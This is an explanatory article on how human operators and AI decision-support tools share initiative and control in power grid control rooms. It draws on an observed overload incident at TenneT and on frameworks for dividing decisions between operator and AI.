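# Human-AI teaming in power grid control rooms: how operators and AI share initiative and control

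## What grid operators decide and why it is getting harder

In human-AI teaming in power grid control rooms, operators and AI software work together to keep a high-voltage grid within its limits. Either may contribute to a decision, and the division of work between them can change with the situation. So far, this is more an ambition than a practice. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the use of AI-based decision support in control rooms is "still in its infancy", and GridOptions, which advises operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT, is one of the first such tools in use.

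A company that runs a high-voltage grid is called a transmission system operator, or TSO, but "operator" on its own means a person in the company's control room. Many countries have a single TSO, such as Svenska Kraftnät in Sweden or Statnett in Norway. A TSO carries power from large producers to the regional networks, which other companies run. It must do so securely, although *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a study of control room work in the Nordic countries, notes that it has no responsibility for the producers or consumers themselves. In the Netherlands, TenneT's 380 and 220 kilovolt lines form the national backbone, and its 150 and 110 kilovolt lines serve the regions.

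Much of the detail below comes from TenneT's regional control room. For the design thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight operators there during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and talked with four of them. These observations give a good picture of how the work goes but are weak evidence for how often anything happens.

### Congestion and the N-1 criterion

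Power spreads over all the paths between producers and consumers, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current), so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When wind farms in one region produce more than usual, the extra power may therefore load a line that neither the producer nor the buyer knows about. A line or transformer is congested when the flow on it approaches or exceeds its limit.

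The limit depends largely on heat. An overloaded conductor warms up, and an overhead line sags until it touches something or its protection equipment disconnects it. The power it was carrying immediately shifts to the remaining lines, some of which may then exceed their own limits and disconnect in turn. One overload can therefore cascade into a blackout across a large area, so operators have to act before a line fails.

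Operators also have to act before a line is overloaded. TSOs follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. For example, if two parallel circuits between the same substations can carry 100 MW each and together carry 120 MW, each runs at 60% of its limit. If one trips, all 120 MW moves to the other, which then runs at 120%. The pair fails the criterion even though neither circuit was near its limit before the trip. To pass, the two circuits can carry at most 100 MW together, half their combined limit.

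Koster writes that planning typically treats only half of the physical capacity as usable. That rule comes from the case of two circuits and doesn't apply generally. Three identical 100 MW circuits can safely share 200 MW, since any two of them can carry it, and four can share 300 MW. A real grid has many loops, so the power from a lost line spreads unevenly over many others. The safe loading therefore differs from line to line and changes whenever somebody operates a switch. Operators find it with a contingency study, which removes components from a model of the grid one at a time and calculates the resulting flows. TenneT's control room therefore displays both the current loadings, called N-0, and the loadings that would follow a loss, called N-1.

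Koster reports that in practice operators may let the N-1 loading stand at 100 to 120% for a time, which in the paired case means 50 to 60% of physical capacity. The two circuits above, at 60% each, would be at the top of that range. Operators accept this knowing that the wrong failure in the meantime would cause an overload. The loading they accept depends partly on cooling, because overhead lines shed heat better than underground cables.

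### What operators can do about it

A remedial action is a measure that relieves congestion. Operators at TenneT most often use topological actions, which reroute power by changing how lines and substations connect. Inside a substation, lines meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler separates the lines into two groups, so power that flowed through it takes another route. The switching itself is quick and requires no payment to producers, but it wears the equipment, and operators must first check that nobody is working near the switch.

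Finding the right switch is difficult. Ten couplers, each open or closed, already allow 1,024 configurations. A configuration that relieves one line may overload another, upset the local voltage or push power up from the 150 kV network into the 380 kV backbone. Each candidate must also satisfy the N-1 criterion, now and under the conditions forecast for the coming hours.

When switching is not enough, operators turn to redispatch. They pay producers to change their output, or instruct them to in an emergency, so that the flows change. Lowering output on the sending side of a congested line directly reduces the load on it. Redispatch costs money, and it takes time because the TSO has to reach agreement with outside companies. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, written at the French TSO RTE, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) note that starting up production can take hours.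 They also include batteries and small cuts in consumption among the measures operators can use.

If other measures are not enough, operators can temporarily give up redundancy. For example, they may isolate a section of the grid as a "pocket" so that power stops flowing through it and the overload disappears. That section then no longer meets the N-1 criterion, and one more failure could cut customers off. Operators accept this risk only under close monitoring, usually while they wait for a slower measure to take effect.

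Sometimes the best decision is to do nothing. If the price forecast suggests that producers will soon cut their output anyway, or the weather is about to change, the congestion may pass on its own.

None of these measures is always best. A cheap topological action may leave a thin margin, and a safe redispatch may cost a great deal to guard against an overload that never comes. Operators also have fewer options as time passes, since a producer that needs three hours to start can't relieve an overload twenty minutes away. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) notes that operators of real grids deal with most congestion before it occurs, and this is one reason why. Their decisions fall into three timeframes: day-ahead, intraday (later the same day) and real time. Deciding earlier gives operators more options but makes them rely on forecasts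 instead of the known state of the grid.

### The people and the tools

TenneT divides the work between regional and senior operators. A regional operator looks after one part of the grid, coordinates maintenance, carries out planned switching and solves simple congestion problems, often under supervision. The senior operator oversees the entire network that the room controls, takes over when congestion is complex or critical, decides on redispatch and plans ahead. The senior operator sits in the middle with the regional operators around them, and everybody faces a shared wall of displays. Many operators began as field workers at substations, and TenneT trains them itself because no outside course covers the job.

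Each operator has six screens of their own. The tools that Koster found in use, all of them deployed, include the following.

| Tool | What operators use it for |
|---|---|
| SCADA/EMS (the supervisory control and energy management system) | Live flows, voltages and alarms, the map of the grid, and contingency studies |
| PowerFactory | Forecasts of line loading for the hours ahead |
| GridOptions | Proposals for relieving congestion; still at an early stage of development |
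| GoPax | Producers' plans, and redispatch requests to them |
| Price forecasts, weather radar, maintenance schedules | Judging whether a problem will grow, pass or turn out to have an innocent cause |
| Telephone | Agreement and confirmation from producers, colleagues and crews on site |

Operators alternate between monitoring the grid and intervening, and even monitoring is active work. An operator who sees an unusual flow guesses at the cause, checks the weather or the maintenance schedule for supporting evidence, and runs a study to test the guess. Koster describes operators who treated each problem as an open case and followed it until it was resolved, sometimes with a notepad and often from memory.

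When an overload demands action, operators focus on that one problem. Some operators watched little more than the bar charts of line loading at that point, and further information about long-term matters got in their way. Operators may return to monitoring before the problem is solved, for example while they wait for a producer to answer a redispatch request, and a second problem may already be developing. Andersen and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States describe a similar overlap of duties in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (2021): teams of three to five people, typically on twelve-hour shifts, watch the system, answer alarms, assess reliability, write switching orders and talk to other control centres.

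### Situation awareness

Monitoring builds situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley described in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the task at hand, and projecting what will come next. In the two-circuit example, an operator perceives that each circuit carries 60 MW and understands that losing either would put the other at 120%. An operator who also knows that the wind is rising can project that the flow will probably reach 140 MW within the hour.

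The levels can fail separately. A correct reading helps little if the operator misses what it means for N-1 security, and an operator who understands the present state can still misjudge the next hour. According to Andersen and colleagues, members of a team also need a good understanding of their own part and the same understanding of the parts they share. If a regional operator knows that a line is out for maintenance and the senior operator does not, the senior operator may plan to reroute power through it.

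Marot and colleagues describe novices who have to reason slowly through situations that an expert recognises at a glance, and whose attention narrows while they do it. But a confident expert can overlook the one detail that makes a case unusual. Expertise is also specific to one part of the system, and an operator who moves to another part may need months of study to learn it.

### Why the work is getting harder

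ACER, the agency through which the EU's national energy regulators cooperate, publishes a rough measure of how much congestion TSOs now have to manage. Its *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025) puts the cost for the EU at €4.3 billion in 2024, for measures that amounted to 60 TWh, comparable to Austria's power demand. The cost rose by about a quarter to €5.4 billion in 2025, according to iEnergeia.gr's account of ACER's latest findings, *Τα εμπόδια που κρατούν «κλειδωμένα» 4 δισ. ευρώ ετησίως στην αγορά ηλεκτρισμού*. A growing part of that money went on voltage control after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, so overloaded lines do not explain the whole increase.

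The European Commission estimates that congestion cost €5.2 billion in 2022 and could cost €26 billion in 2030, as the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα reported in *Η ΕΕ επιστρατεύει τα έσοδα από την ηλεκτρική συμφόρηση για νέες διασυνδέσεις* (2026). Together with ACER's figures, these estimates suggest a fall in costs followed by a rise, though the Commission and ACER may not count the same things. Costs also move with energy prices, so they only roughly indicate how often an operator has to act.

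Operators' decisions are getting harder mainly because of the growth of renewables, which supplied half of the EU's electricity in 2025, according to ACER's *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026). Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so the places where power enters the grid and the lines that carry it change from hour to hour. Flows also shift as producers and consumers respond to prices, which swung about five times as much within a day in 2025 as in 2020. Since October 2025, most trade in the EU's day-ahead market has been in 15-minute blocks, which allows schedules to change four times an hour. Meanwhile, grid construction is slow, partly because of public opposition to new lines. TSOs therefore run existing lines closer to their limits, and operators' trusted solutions may no longer work for the new flow patterns.

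More variable flows are also harder to forecast, and an error of a few dozen megawatts matters more on a line with little spare capacity. At TenneT, forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not show what caused the congestion they predicted. When a forecast disagreed with live measurements, operators had to trace the difference by hand through several systems while the grid remained at risk.

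Staff at the Nordic TSOs report a similar trend, with exceptions. Most of the 15 who answered Svensson's questionnaire said that the power system was becoming less predictable, and one who balances production against consumption called the work more stressful. But those who monitor security limits said that better tools had made that task easier, and the switching engineers reported no change in their tasks. Fifteen answers are too few to establish how workload has changed for operators who handle congestion, but they suggest that the burden falls unevenly and that good software can reduce it.

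Software can also make the work harder. Marot and colleagues argue that control rooms have met each new problem with another application or screen, until operators face dozens of displays with little guidance on what to do. In interviews for *Navigating the Future Control Room* (Svensson, Osvalder and Borell, 2024), two people from transmission operations said new tools arrived faster than routines could adapt. Alarms cause a similar problem, since one fault can set off a series of them, and others sound for no good reason or continue after an operator has dealt with the cause. Another advisory tool gives operators more to check, unless it takes over some of the checking they now do themselves.

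Some of that checking seems well suited to software, which can compare forecasts with measurements continuously and test thousands of switching combinations in the time an operator needs to test a few. But somebody has to answer for the risk of leaving a region without redundancy for an hour, and Marot and colleagues hold that only people can reasonably do so today. Besides the final choice, a decision involves noticing the problem, interpreting it, proposing remedies and executing one of them. An operator who picks from a list that software drew up has already left much of this work to the software. Which of these parts can an AI take on while a person still controls the outcome?

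## How an operator and today's software handle an unexpected overload

While Koster was in TenneT's regional control room, part of the grid became overloaded although the forecast had shown no problem there. The thesis describes one operator's response, from the first high reading to the discovery of the cause. All the software involved was already in ordinary use, so the episode shows how people and machines divide a decision today, without the two-way teamwork that later designs propose.

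### The observation study

Koster shadowed the eight operators over two half-shifts, including the handover between crews, and talked with two senior and two regional operators. The operators thought aloud as they worked where possible. Koster saved questions for quiet moments to avoid interrupting critical tasks.

TenneT allowed no photography or recording devices in the room, so Koster worked from handwritten notes with times, sketches of screens and personal audio notes. Nobody can replay the events to check the account. Koster also started without a fixed focus and did not systematically sort the actions into categories that could be counted and compared. Control room experts later reviewed the analysis for accuracy.

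One well-described case is enough to show that serious congestion can occur without being forecast, and that an operator may have to find the cause by hand. But eight hours with one TSO can't establish how often this happens or whether operators elsewhere would respond the same way. The study is even weaker evidence of what operators think, because Koster had to reconstruct some of the reasoning from remarks, and people who explain a decision afterwards often make it sound tidier than it was.

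Koster picked this incident because it clearly illustrated the interaction with the tools, and notes that operators can end other overloads with a single quick switching change. This incident is probably more complicated than much of what operators deal with, so it is useful for seeing the whole range of their work but is a poor guide to an average day.

### The Joint Control Framework

To map the incident, Koster used the Joint Control Framework, a notation that Lundberg and Johansson (2020) introduced in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*. They tested it on an episode from a simulated air traffic control tower and on a design for managing drone traffic. Lundberg and Johansson argue that earlier schemes, which often assigned a machine one level of automation from fully manual to fully autonomous, no longer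 fit control rooms where many automated systems run side by side. Some of these systems act on their own, others only display numbers, and control moves between them and the operator.

Their notation charts an episode on what they call a score. Time runs from left to right, as in music, and six lines represent levels of abstraction. The bottom two levels concern how people or machines do something, the middle two what they do, and the top two why they do it. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) give examples of each level from congestion management. They call the fifth level "goals", while Lundberg and Johansson called it "effects".

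| Level | Concerns | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | Why | Seeing the situation as congestion and not as a voltage problem or maintenance work |
| 5. Goals | Why | Avoiding overloads, or having a backup plan for trouble that may come |
| 4. Values | What | Putting safety before efficiency |
| 3. Generic | What | A reusable plan for reconfiguring a substation, which operators adjust to the case |
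| 2. Implementation | How | A specific sequence of switching actions that respects the limits of each breaker |
| 1. Physical | How | The location and status of one breaker, or the telephone call that directs somebody to switch it |

The marks on these lines show when a person or machine takes in information (a perception point), chooses what to do (a decision point) or acts on the process (an action point). For software, the TenneT work adds separate marks for presenting information and for suggesting an action. When an operator reads a power line's loading from a display, the perception point is at the physical level. If the operator then decides to put safety before cost, the decision point is three lines higher, at the level of values.

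An action's level depends on what it controls, not the device used. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a lever. Pulling it is an action at the physical level if it sets an object's speed, but at the level of values if it sets how the automation balances two goals. Similarly, in a control room, a mouse click that opens a breaker would be at a different level from a click that makes software prefer safer plans.

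A score also shows the gap between the levels at which the software and the operator work. When software presents a reading at level 1 and the operator has to decide at level 4, the operator must rely on their own competence to get from one to the other. The framework describes this gap but does not measure whether the people and machines performed well, and an analyst still has to judge the level of each thought from what somebody said or did.

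### The decision ladder and its shortcuts

The decision ladder, a model that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1986, also describes how a person gets from a reading to a decision. The ladder has two legs. A person climbs the left leg by detecting that something is wrong, gathering observations, working out what state the system is in and finally considering which goals are at stake. The person then descends the right leg by choosing a target state, turning it into a task, picking a procedure and carrying it out.

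Experts often skip the upper rungs. Lundberg and Johansson describe "shunts" between the two legs, by which a person who only partly understands a situation recognises it and moves straight to a prepared task. Suppose the same line fills up every windy afternoon and opening a particular coupler has always relieved it. An operator who knows this can propose the coupler at once, without working out again where the power comes from. Koster saw this kind of recognition in operators who needed only a glance at the control room's wall map of the grid, which looks like a dense tangle to an outsider, to see where problems were clustering and how flows were shifting.

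A shortcut helps when time is short, but it relies on the current overload resembling earlier ones. If the line is overloaded for a different reason, switching the usual coupler may relieve it too little or push the overload elsewhere. The operator then has to return to the steps the shortcut skipped, with less time left.

### The incident, step by step

The operator first saw the loading of one branch (a line or transformer) rise to 110%. Koster does not specify whether this was the current loading (N-0) or the loading that would follow the loss of another component (N-1), so the percentages don't show how close the equipment was to damage.

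The operator watched the fluctuations and decided to prepare a backup plan but not to intervene yet. They opened the grid map and looked for nearby equipment that could relieve the overload. On the score, this is a perception at the physical level followed by a decision at the level of goals, because having a backup ready is itself a goal.

**Conflict with the forecast.** The operator next opened the forecast, which showed no such congestion. The operator judged that the forecast had missed the overload and began to think of possible causes. This was a choice of frame. A faulty measurement can also make a live reading disagree with a forecast, and an operator who suspected one would have checked the sensor before looking for ways to move power.

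**Escalation.** The loading then reached 120%, and alarms confirmed that it was serious. The operator decided to act immediately and tried the usual first remedy, looking for a way to reroute the power. This was a shortcut in Rasmussen's sense, because the operator went straight from a crossed threshold to a known procedure while the cause was still unknown. The shortcut was sensible, since an operator can often move power off a branch without knowing who produced it.

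The operator used the map to work out two ways to reroute the power and tested each in a contingency study. Neither relieved the congestion adequately. A switching solution may still have existed, since the operator had tested only two of a great many configurations.

The next measure in the usual order was redispatch, but the operator recognised that it was too slow for the emergency. A forced shutdown was also possible but risky. With the standard measures exhausted, the operator redefined the task from removing the overload to finding a temporary measure that would protect the grid until a lasting one took effect.

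**Isolation.** The operator went back to the map and found a section that could be isolated. A study confirmed that isolating it would resolve the congestion but sacrifice N-1 security. The operator accepted this, specified the order of switching and passed it to the regional manager to carry out. This step moved down the score from values, where the operator gave up redundancy to relieve the congestion, through the switching sequence at the level of implementation, to the switches themselves.

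The operator then opened GoPax, the system for dealing with producers, which showed a surplus of 50 MW and the producers available to reduce it. The operator chose one and entered a redispatch ticket. The expected relief was too small, so the operator entered a second ticket for another producer, and the system showed that the two together would be enough. Until the redispatch took effect, the grid depended on the isolation, and the operator kept checking that it held.

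Meanwhile, the operator returned to the question of what had caused the surplus. PowerFactory, the forecasting software, showed both the output that producers had declared and their metered output. One plant had declared 0 MW but was producing 70 MW. After checking other systems, the operator concluded that the plant was running despite its declaration and had caused the surplus. The 70 MW was the plant's whole output, so it need not match the 50 MW surplus that redispatch had to deal with. The operator still had to report the discrepancy and have the forecasts corrected.

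Koster gives no duration for these steps, so we cannot tell how long the grid went without full N-1 security. The operator noticed near the beginning that something was missing from the forecast, but identified the plant only after isolating part of the grid and ordering redispatch from two producers.

### What the software did and what the operator did

In this incident, the operator was involved in every part of the decision, while the software mainly displayed values and ran calculations.

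| Part of the decision | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Displayed the loading and raised alarms | Saw the early rise and found the conflict with the forecast |
| Interpreting | Displayed declared and measured output when the operator looked for them | Thought of possible causes, checked them and identified the plant |
| Proposing | Calculated the effects of the operator's ideas and listed available producers | Devised two ways to reroute power and then the isolation |
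| Choosing | No part | Accepted the loss of N-1 security and selected both producers |
| Executing | Processed the redispatch tickets | Specified the switching, which the regional manager carried out |

Koster concludes that the systems served as an information provider and calculator. The operator needed the calculations because no one can work out in their head how power will spread through a meshed network after a switch opens. Without them, the operator would have been guessing whether the isolation would work. But apart from the live displays and alarms, the software did little until the operator had decided what to look at or test. It didn't suggest any switching options or warn that two of its own figures contradicted each other.

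Three parts of the work came from the operator alone. First, when the live loading differed from the forecast, the operator hypothesised that the forecast had left something out. Second, the operator recognised the need to look for a temporary remedy instead of a lasting one. Third, the operator weighed the present overload against the chance that another component would fail while the grid lacked redundancy. The operator could use the study to calculate how the isolation would affect the flows and N-1 security, but still had to decide whether the trade-off was worth making.

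This record shows only what the deployed tools did not do. A program could be made to generate hypotheses about a missing 70 MW and estimate the probability of a second failure in the next hour. One incident with limited tools can't establish who should make the final trade-off, so the case for leaving it with the operator has to be based on responsibility and on knowledge that the systems lack.

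The control room already had an AI tool, GridOptions, but it plays no part in Koster's account of the incident. GridOptions takes its data from PowerFactory and recommends remedies for congestion forecast within the next 24 hours. The forecast showed no congestion here, so GridOptions probably had no problem to solve. Koster describes the tools as a chain, in which live measurements feed forecasts and forecasts feed recommendations. Each step saves the operator work but also moves the result further from the raw data. An error entered near the start of the chain, and the operator had to go back to the measurements to find it.

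### Where an AI could have helped

The most obvious opportunity for automated help was the mismatch between 0 and 70 MW. Koster suggests that AI could continuously compare forecasts with live measurements to detect deviations early, but the thesis leaves this to future work and includes no prototype. A single plant would hardly need AI for this, since subtracting one number from the other is enough.

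The difficulty lies in choosing which mismatches to report. Many producers deviate a little from their plans, and most deviations have no effect on the branch that worries the operator. Software could rank them by multiplying each deviation by the share of the extra power that reaches the branch:

*added flow = (measured output − declared output) × share reaching the branch*

Suppose that half of the extra power from the plant running 70 MW above its plan reached the congested branch, adding 35 MW there. If a distant plant exceeded its plan by 200 MW but only 5% of that reached the branch, it would add 10 MW. The smaller deviation would deserve attention first. These shares are invented, but network models can calculate real ones. Machine learning might help by estimating which deviations are normal for a given plant at a given hour.

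With such a warning at 110%, the operator could have telephoned the plant before the loading reached 120%. If the plant had been able to cut its output quickly, the isolation might have been shorter or unnecessary, and TenneT might have needed less redispatch from others. If not, the operator would have faced the same emergency with a better explanation of it. We can't tell from Koster's account which would have happened, or whether the plant was one of the two producers that received a ticket.

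The benefit is also easier to see now that the cause is known. Koster draws on a warning by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of the study of joint human-machine systems, that people often learn only in hindsight which information was the right information. During the incident, the mismatch might have been listed among many harmless ones, and operators already deal with too many alarms. To judge the idea fairly, somebody would need to test it on months of past data and count how many warnings operators would have had to dismiss for each useful one.

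Software could also have helped search for switching options. In the time the operator took to test two configurations, it might have tested thousands and found one that relieved the branch and preserved N-1 security, which would have made the isolation unnecessary. Even an unsuccessful search would have given the operator better grounds for giving up redundancy. The search would have had to start from live measurements, since the forecast was wrong, and finish within minutes. Koster and colleagues include a fast search of this kind among three proposed collaboration patterns, all untested.

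Before the first redispatch ticket, software could also have calculated that one producer would not be enough and proposed a suitable pair. Koster thinks part of the requests to producers and the communication with them could be automated. This would have spared the operator some work under pressure, but it would not have made the producers respond faster.

With each of these changes, software would do more of the noticing, interpreting or proposing, while the operator would still decide whether to run without N-1 security. The changes would also depend on sound data. Once the operator had found the plant, the forecast needed to be rerun with the plant's real output. If the forecast had still used the declared 0 MW, GridOptions would have kept planning for a grid in which the plant was switched off.

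## Ways of dividing a decision between operator and AI

In the TenneT incident, the software measured and calculated, and the operator did almost everything else. Researchers have proposed many other ways to divide a decision. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an early and influential scheme that used a single scale of ten levels. But one number describes even a single tool poorly, because the tool may do nearly all of one part of a decision and none of another. GridOptions, for example, searches for plans by itself but leaves all switching to the operator.

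### Four stages and five roles

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. When an operator runs a contingency study, for example, software does most of the analysis, but the operator still selects the switching action. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An operator who no longer devises plans has to judge the software's plans instead, which takes a different skill.

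The five roles used to analyze the TenneT incident differ from these stages mainly by splitting selection into proposing and choosing. Software that lists three switching plans shapes the decision, but the operator can still reject all three. Noticing also takes more than acquiring information, since TenneT's systems held both figures for the plant's output but did not report the mismatch.

According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, critics say that levels of automation lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning and that a system can move between them during use. In studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning found that such models did little to predict performance. Running a grid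 is probably more like that work than like a simple laboratory task, so it is safer to use the stages to describe who does what than to predict how well an arrangement will work.

### The three AI4REALNET modes

TenneT and RTE both take part in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* sets out three modes.

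In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines much of the information and may suggest one or more good courses of action, but the operator carries out every action. GridOptions, which TenneT has deployed, offers only this mode.

In joint human-AI decision-making, the operator and the AI can each observe the grid, make decisions and act on them. They need two-way communication so that both know who is doing what, when and how. Suppose a line has room for another 20 MW. The operator opens one coupler, which pushes 15 MW onto the line, while the AI opens another that also adds 15 MW. Each action would pass a study that ignored the other, but together they overload the line by 10 MW.

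The project also describes a milder version of joint decision-making, in which the AI gives specific advice that the operator accepts, rejects or modifies, and each learns from the other. On screen, this may look much like AI-assisted control. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype called the Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant, which displays recommendations beside alerts, a timeline and a view of the grid. In its example of an overloaded line, the assistant offers a switching change at one substation or a 3 MW cut at a generator, and the operator decides whether to adopt either. The main difference from GridOptions is that the assistant continuously learns from operators' decisions. Amokrane-ferka, Dussartre and Renoir (2024) also designed a two-way assistant, and they considered end users'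 needs from the start because people tend to reject systems that neglect those needs.

Full AI-based control relies on what the project calls autonomous primitives, simple functions that run by themselves and are easy for operators to understand. For example, one might keep a particular line below its limit by switching within one substation. The mode's name is a little misleading because the operator still combines these functions to accomplish a task. If a fault occurs, the system must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation where the operator can control every detail.

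A similar approach, Playbook control, has some experimental support. The operator picks a preset behaviour, or play, and the machine fills in the details within set limits. In 2022 the National Academies reported that playbooks reduced workload, even in some conditions the plays were not designed for, and that people found them easy to understand. However, much of this work concerned military uses such as controlling several drones, and the National Academies found that nobody had yet combined playbooks with AI based on deep learning. They also called for research on whether people who control a system this way stay aware enough to notice when they must step in.

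That awareness matters because the fallback is the weakest part of full AI-based control. It assumes that an operator can take over the moment the AI fails. Chanel, Roy and colleagues question this assumption in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming*. Mussi and colleagues warn that people who only supervise lose skills they do not use and soon become less vigilant. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well from a failure if automation had been carrying out the actions for them.

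London's ambulance service automated its dispatching in October 1992. The system sent several ambulances to some places and neglected others, and staff went back to a partly manual method the next day (Lew, Boring and Ulrich, *Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations for Energy Systems*, 2022). But those staff had dispatched ambulances by hand until that week. Operators who had let an AI manage congestion for five years would have less practice to fall back on.

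TenneT uses neither joint decision-making nor full AI-based control to manage congestion. The project's members want evidence that GridOptions is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores these modes with it. Until TenneT introduced the tool, operators devised all remedial actions themselves, so even AI-assisted control changed their work considerably.

### Modes from research on driving

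*Cooperation between drivers and automation* (Hoc, Young and Blosseville, 2009) treats the driver and the automation as separate agents whose actions can interfere with each other. This interference is useful when one corrects the other's mistake, but harmful when they work against each other.

Hoc's modes also make sense in a control room. In perception support, the AI improves the operator's view, perhaps by highlighting the line closest to its limit. In mutual control, it checks what the operator is doing and warns of problems. In shared control, both act on the same task at once. In delegation, the operator hands over a function and keeps the rest, while in full automation the AI does everything. *The role of intervening variables in driver–ACC cooperation* treats adaptive cruise control as delegation, since the driver hands over speed but continues to steer.

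In *Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety*, Hoc, Mars and colleagues (2006) tested both delegation and mutual control. With delegation, a device kept the car in the centre of its lane on a test track while the driver controlled the speed. Drivers had difficulty returning to manual steering when the device could not handle a situation. The researchers suspected complacency, though they thought that drivers needed longer experience with the device. With mutual control, a device warned drivers who strayed more than 60 cm from the centre, either with a sound on that side or by moving the steering wheel to prompt a correction. The researchers saw no adverse effects on cooperation. These results may not carry over to grid congestion, because operators usually have minutes to act rather than seconds, but they suggest that an AI can help people without taking over the task.

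A control room version of mutual control would be fairly simple. When an operator selected a coupler, software could automatically run a contingency study and warn that opening the coupler would overload another line after a failure. AI4REALNET has no separate mode for this, but its railway designs for joint decision-making let the AI and the dispatcher check each other's plans.

Shared control is less useful in a grid control room. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) uses the term to mean that a person and an automated system perform one task through one input, such as a steering wheel that both turn. A breaker is either open or closed, so two agents can't each move it part of the way. They could jointly adjust a battery's output, but this would be a small part of congestion management.

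The table shows how the same decision would be made in the other modes. A forecast shows that a line would reach 110% of its limit if another line failed at 16:00, and opening a coupler would prevent the overload.

| Mode | Who notices | Who proposes | Who chooses | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception support (Hoc) | Operator, after the AI highlights the line | Operator | Operator | Operator |
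| Mutual control (Hoc) | Operator | Operator, and the AI checks the plan | Operator | Operator |
| AI-assisted full human control (AI4REALNET) | AI or operator | AI offers plans | Operator | Operator |
| Joint decision-making (AI4REALNET) | Either | Either | Either, or both together | Either |
| Delegation (Hoc), if the operator hands over this substation | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Full AI-based control (AI4REALNET) | AI | AI | AI, within the task that the operator set | AI, or the operator after a fault |
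| Full automation (Hoc) | AI | AI | AI | AI |

The row for joint decision-making is the least informative, because "either" doesn't specify what happens when the operator and the AI choose differently. A TSO would have to settle this before using the mode. The two fullest forms of automation also differ more than their names suggest, because an operator who sets tasks for AI functions is still delegating in Hoc's sense, whereas a system under full automation would need no such instructions.

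### Aviation's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published levels for introducing AI in stages. As Koster summarises them, Level 1 is basic support and recommendations, Level 2 is shared decision-making and Level 3 is advanced automation. These roughly match the three AI4REALNET modes. Koster takes from EASA's guidance that organisations can't skip a level, because each one requires a more mature and explainable system and more operational data. EASA regulates aviation, so its levels do not bind TSOs, but AI4REALNET's members reach a similar view of how GridOptions should develop.

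A level of automation suits a single function better than an entire control room. AI4REALNET's members hold that no one division of work fits every situation, and a TSO could fully automate one task while leaving another to people. Lew and colleagues would divide the work in energy systems by speed. They think AI must make switching decisions that take microseconds to seconds, since a person could only approve them complacently and perhaps too late. For slower tasks such as forecasting and maintenance, they prefer teamwork, with the AI monitoring and preparing analyses for people to interpret. They offer no data for this opinion. Their argument also gives little reason to remove operators from most congestion decisions, which leave minutes or hours to think.

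### Initiative and authority

An AI can take the initiative in starting an exchange without having the authority to decide the outcome. For example, it could warn an operator at 14:00 about an overload expected at 16:00, but the operator would still decide what to do. By contrast, engineers have given protection equipment the authority to disconnect an overloaded line, but it never starts an exchange about one.

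*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes seven interaction modes, six of which differ partly in who starts the interaction. In a request-driven mode, for example, the AI offers predictions or advice only when a person asks. The seventh, delegation, transfers decision-making and control completely. A designer can therefore give an AI more initiative without giving it more authority.

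An AI that takes the initiative influences decisions even when the operator has the final say. If it flags one power line, it draws the operator's attention away from others, and the first plan it displays may become the standard by which the operator judges the rest. The operator's authority also means little without time to use it. An operator who receives a finished plan thirty seconds before the deadline can refuse it but has hardly any chance to find a better one.

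When a person exercises authority also matters. Mussi and colleagues describe designs for air traffic control in which the AI acts only after a person consents, and others in which people can only revise its decisions afterwards. The second arrangement would be risky for grid switching, because an operator can close a coupler again if the flows turn out badly but can't undo an injury to somebody who was working beside it.

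### Changing the division during a shift

The simplest arrangement is fixed allocation, in which designers decide once who does what. Operators always know their tasks, but the division is the same on a quiet night as in a storm. In adaptable automation, the operator can change the division, and in adaptive automation the system can. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term "invocation authority" for the right to change the division. The operator and the system can also share this right, with each suggesting changes for the other to approve.

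Adaptable automation lets operators change the division of work themselves, so they can prepare for the change. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun in which adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and people's preferences, although few studies have compared the two. However, operators may be too busy to ask for help when they most need it, and an adaptive system doesn't have to wait for them. For example, the US Air Force has fighter aircraft with a system that takes control when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies credit this system with saving several lives but note that it may make pilots complacent.

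Koster discusses a more general proposal called RL-HAT, which Jafari Meimandi, Bolton and Beling published in 2023. It would assign each task to a person or a machine according to the task's complexity and urgency and the capabilities of each. Designers could express those capabilities as numbers so that a system could calculate the best allocation as conditions changed. The machine might take routine or urgent calculations, while people would handle new or ambiguous situations. RL-HAT is not a deployed tool in control rooms.

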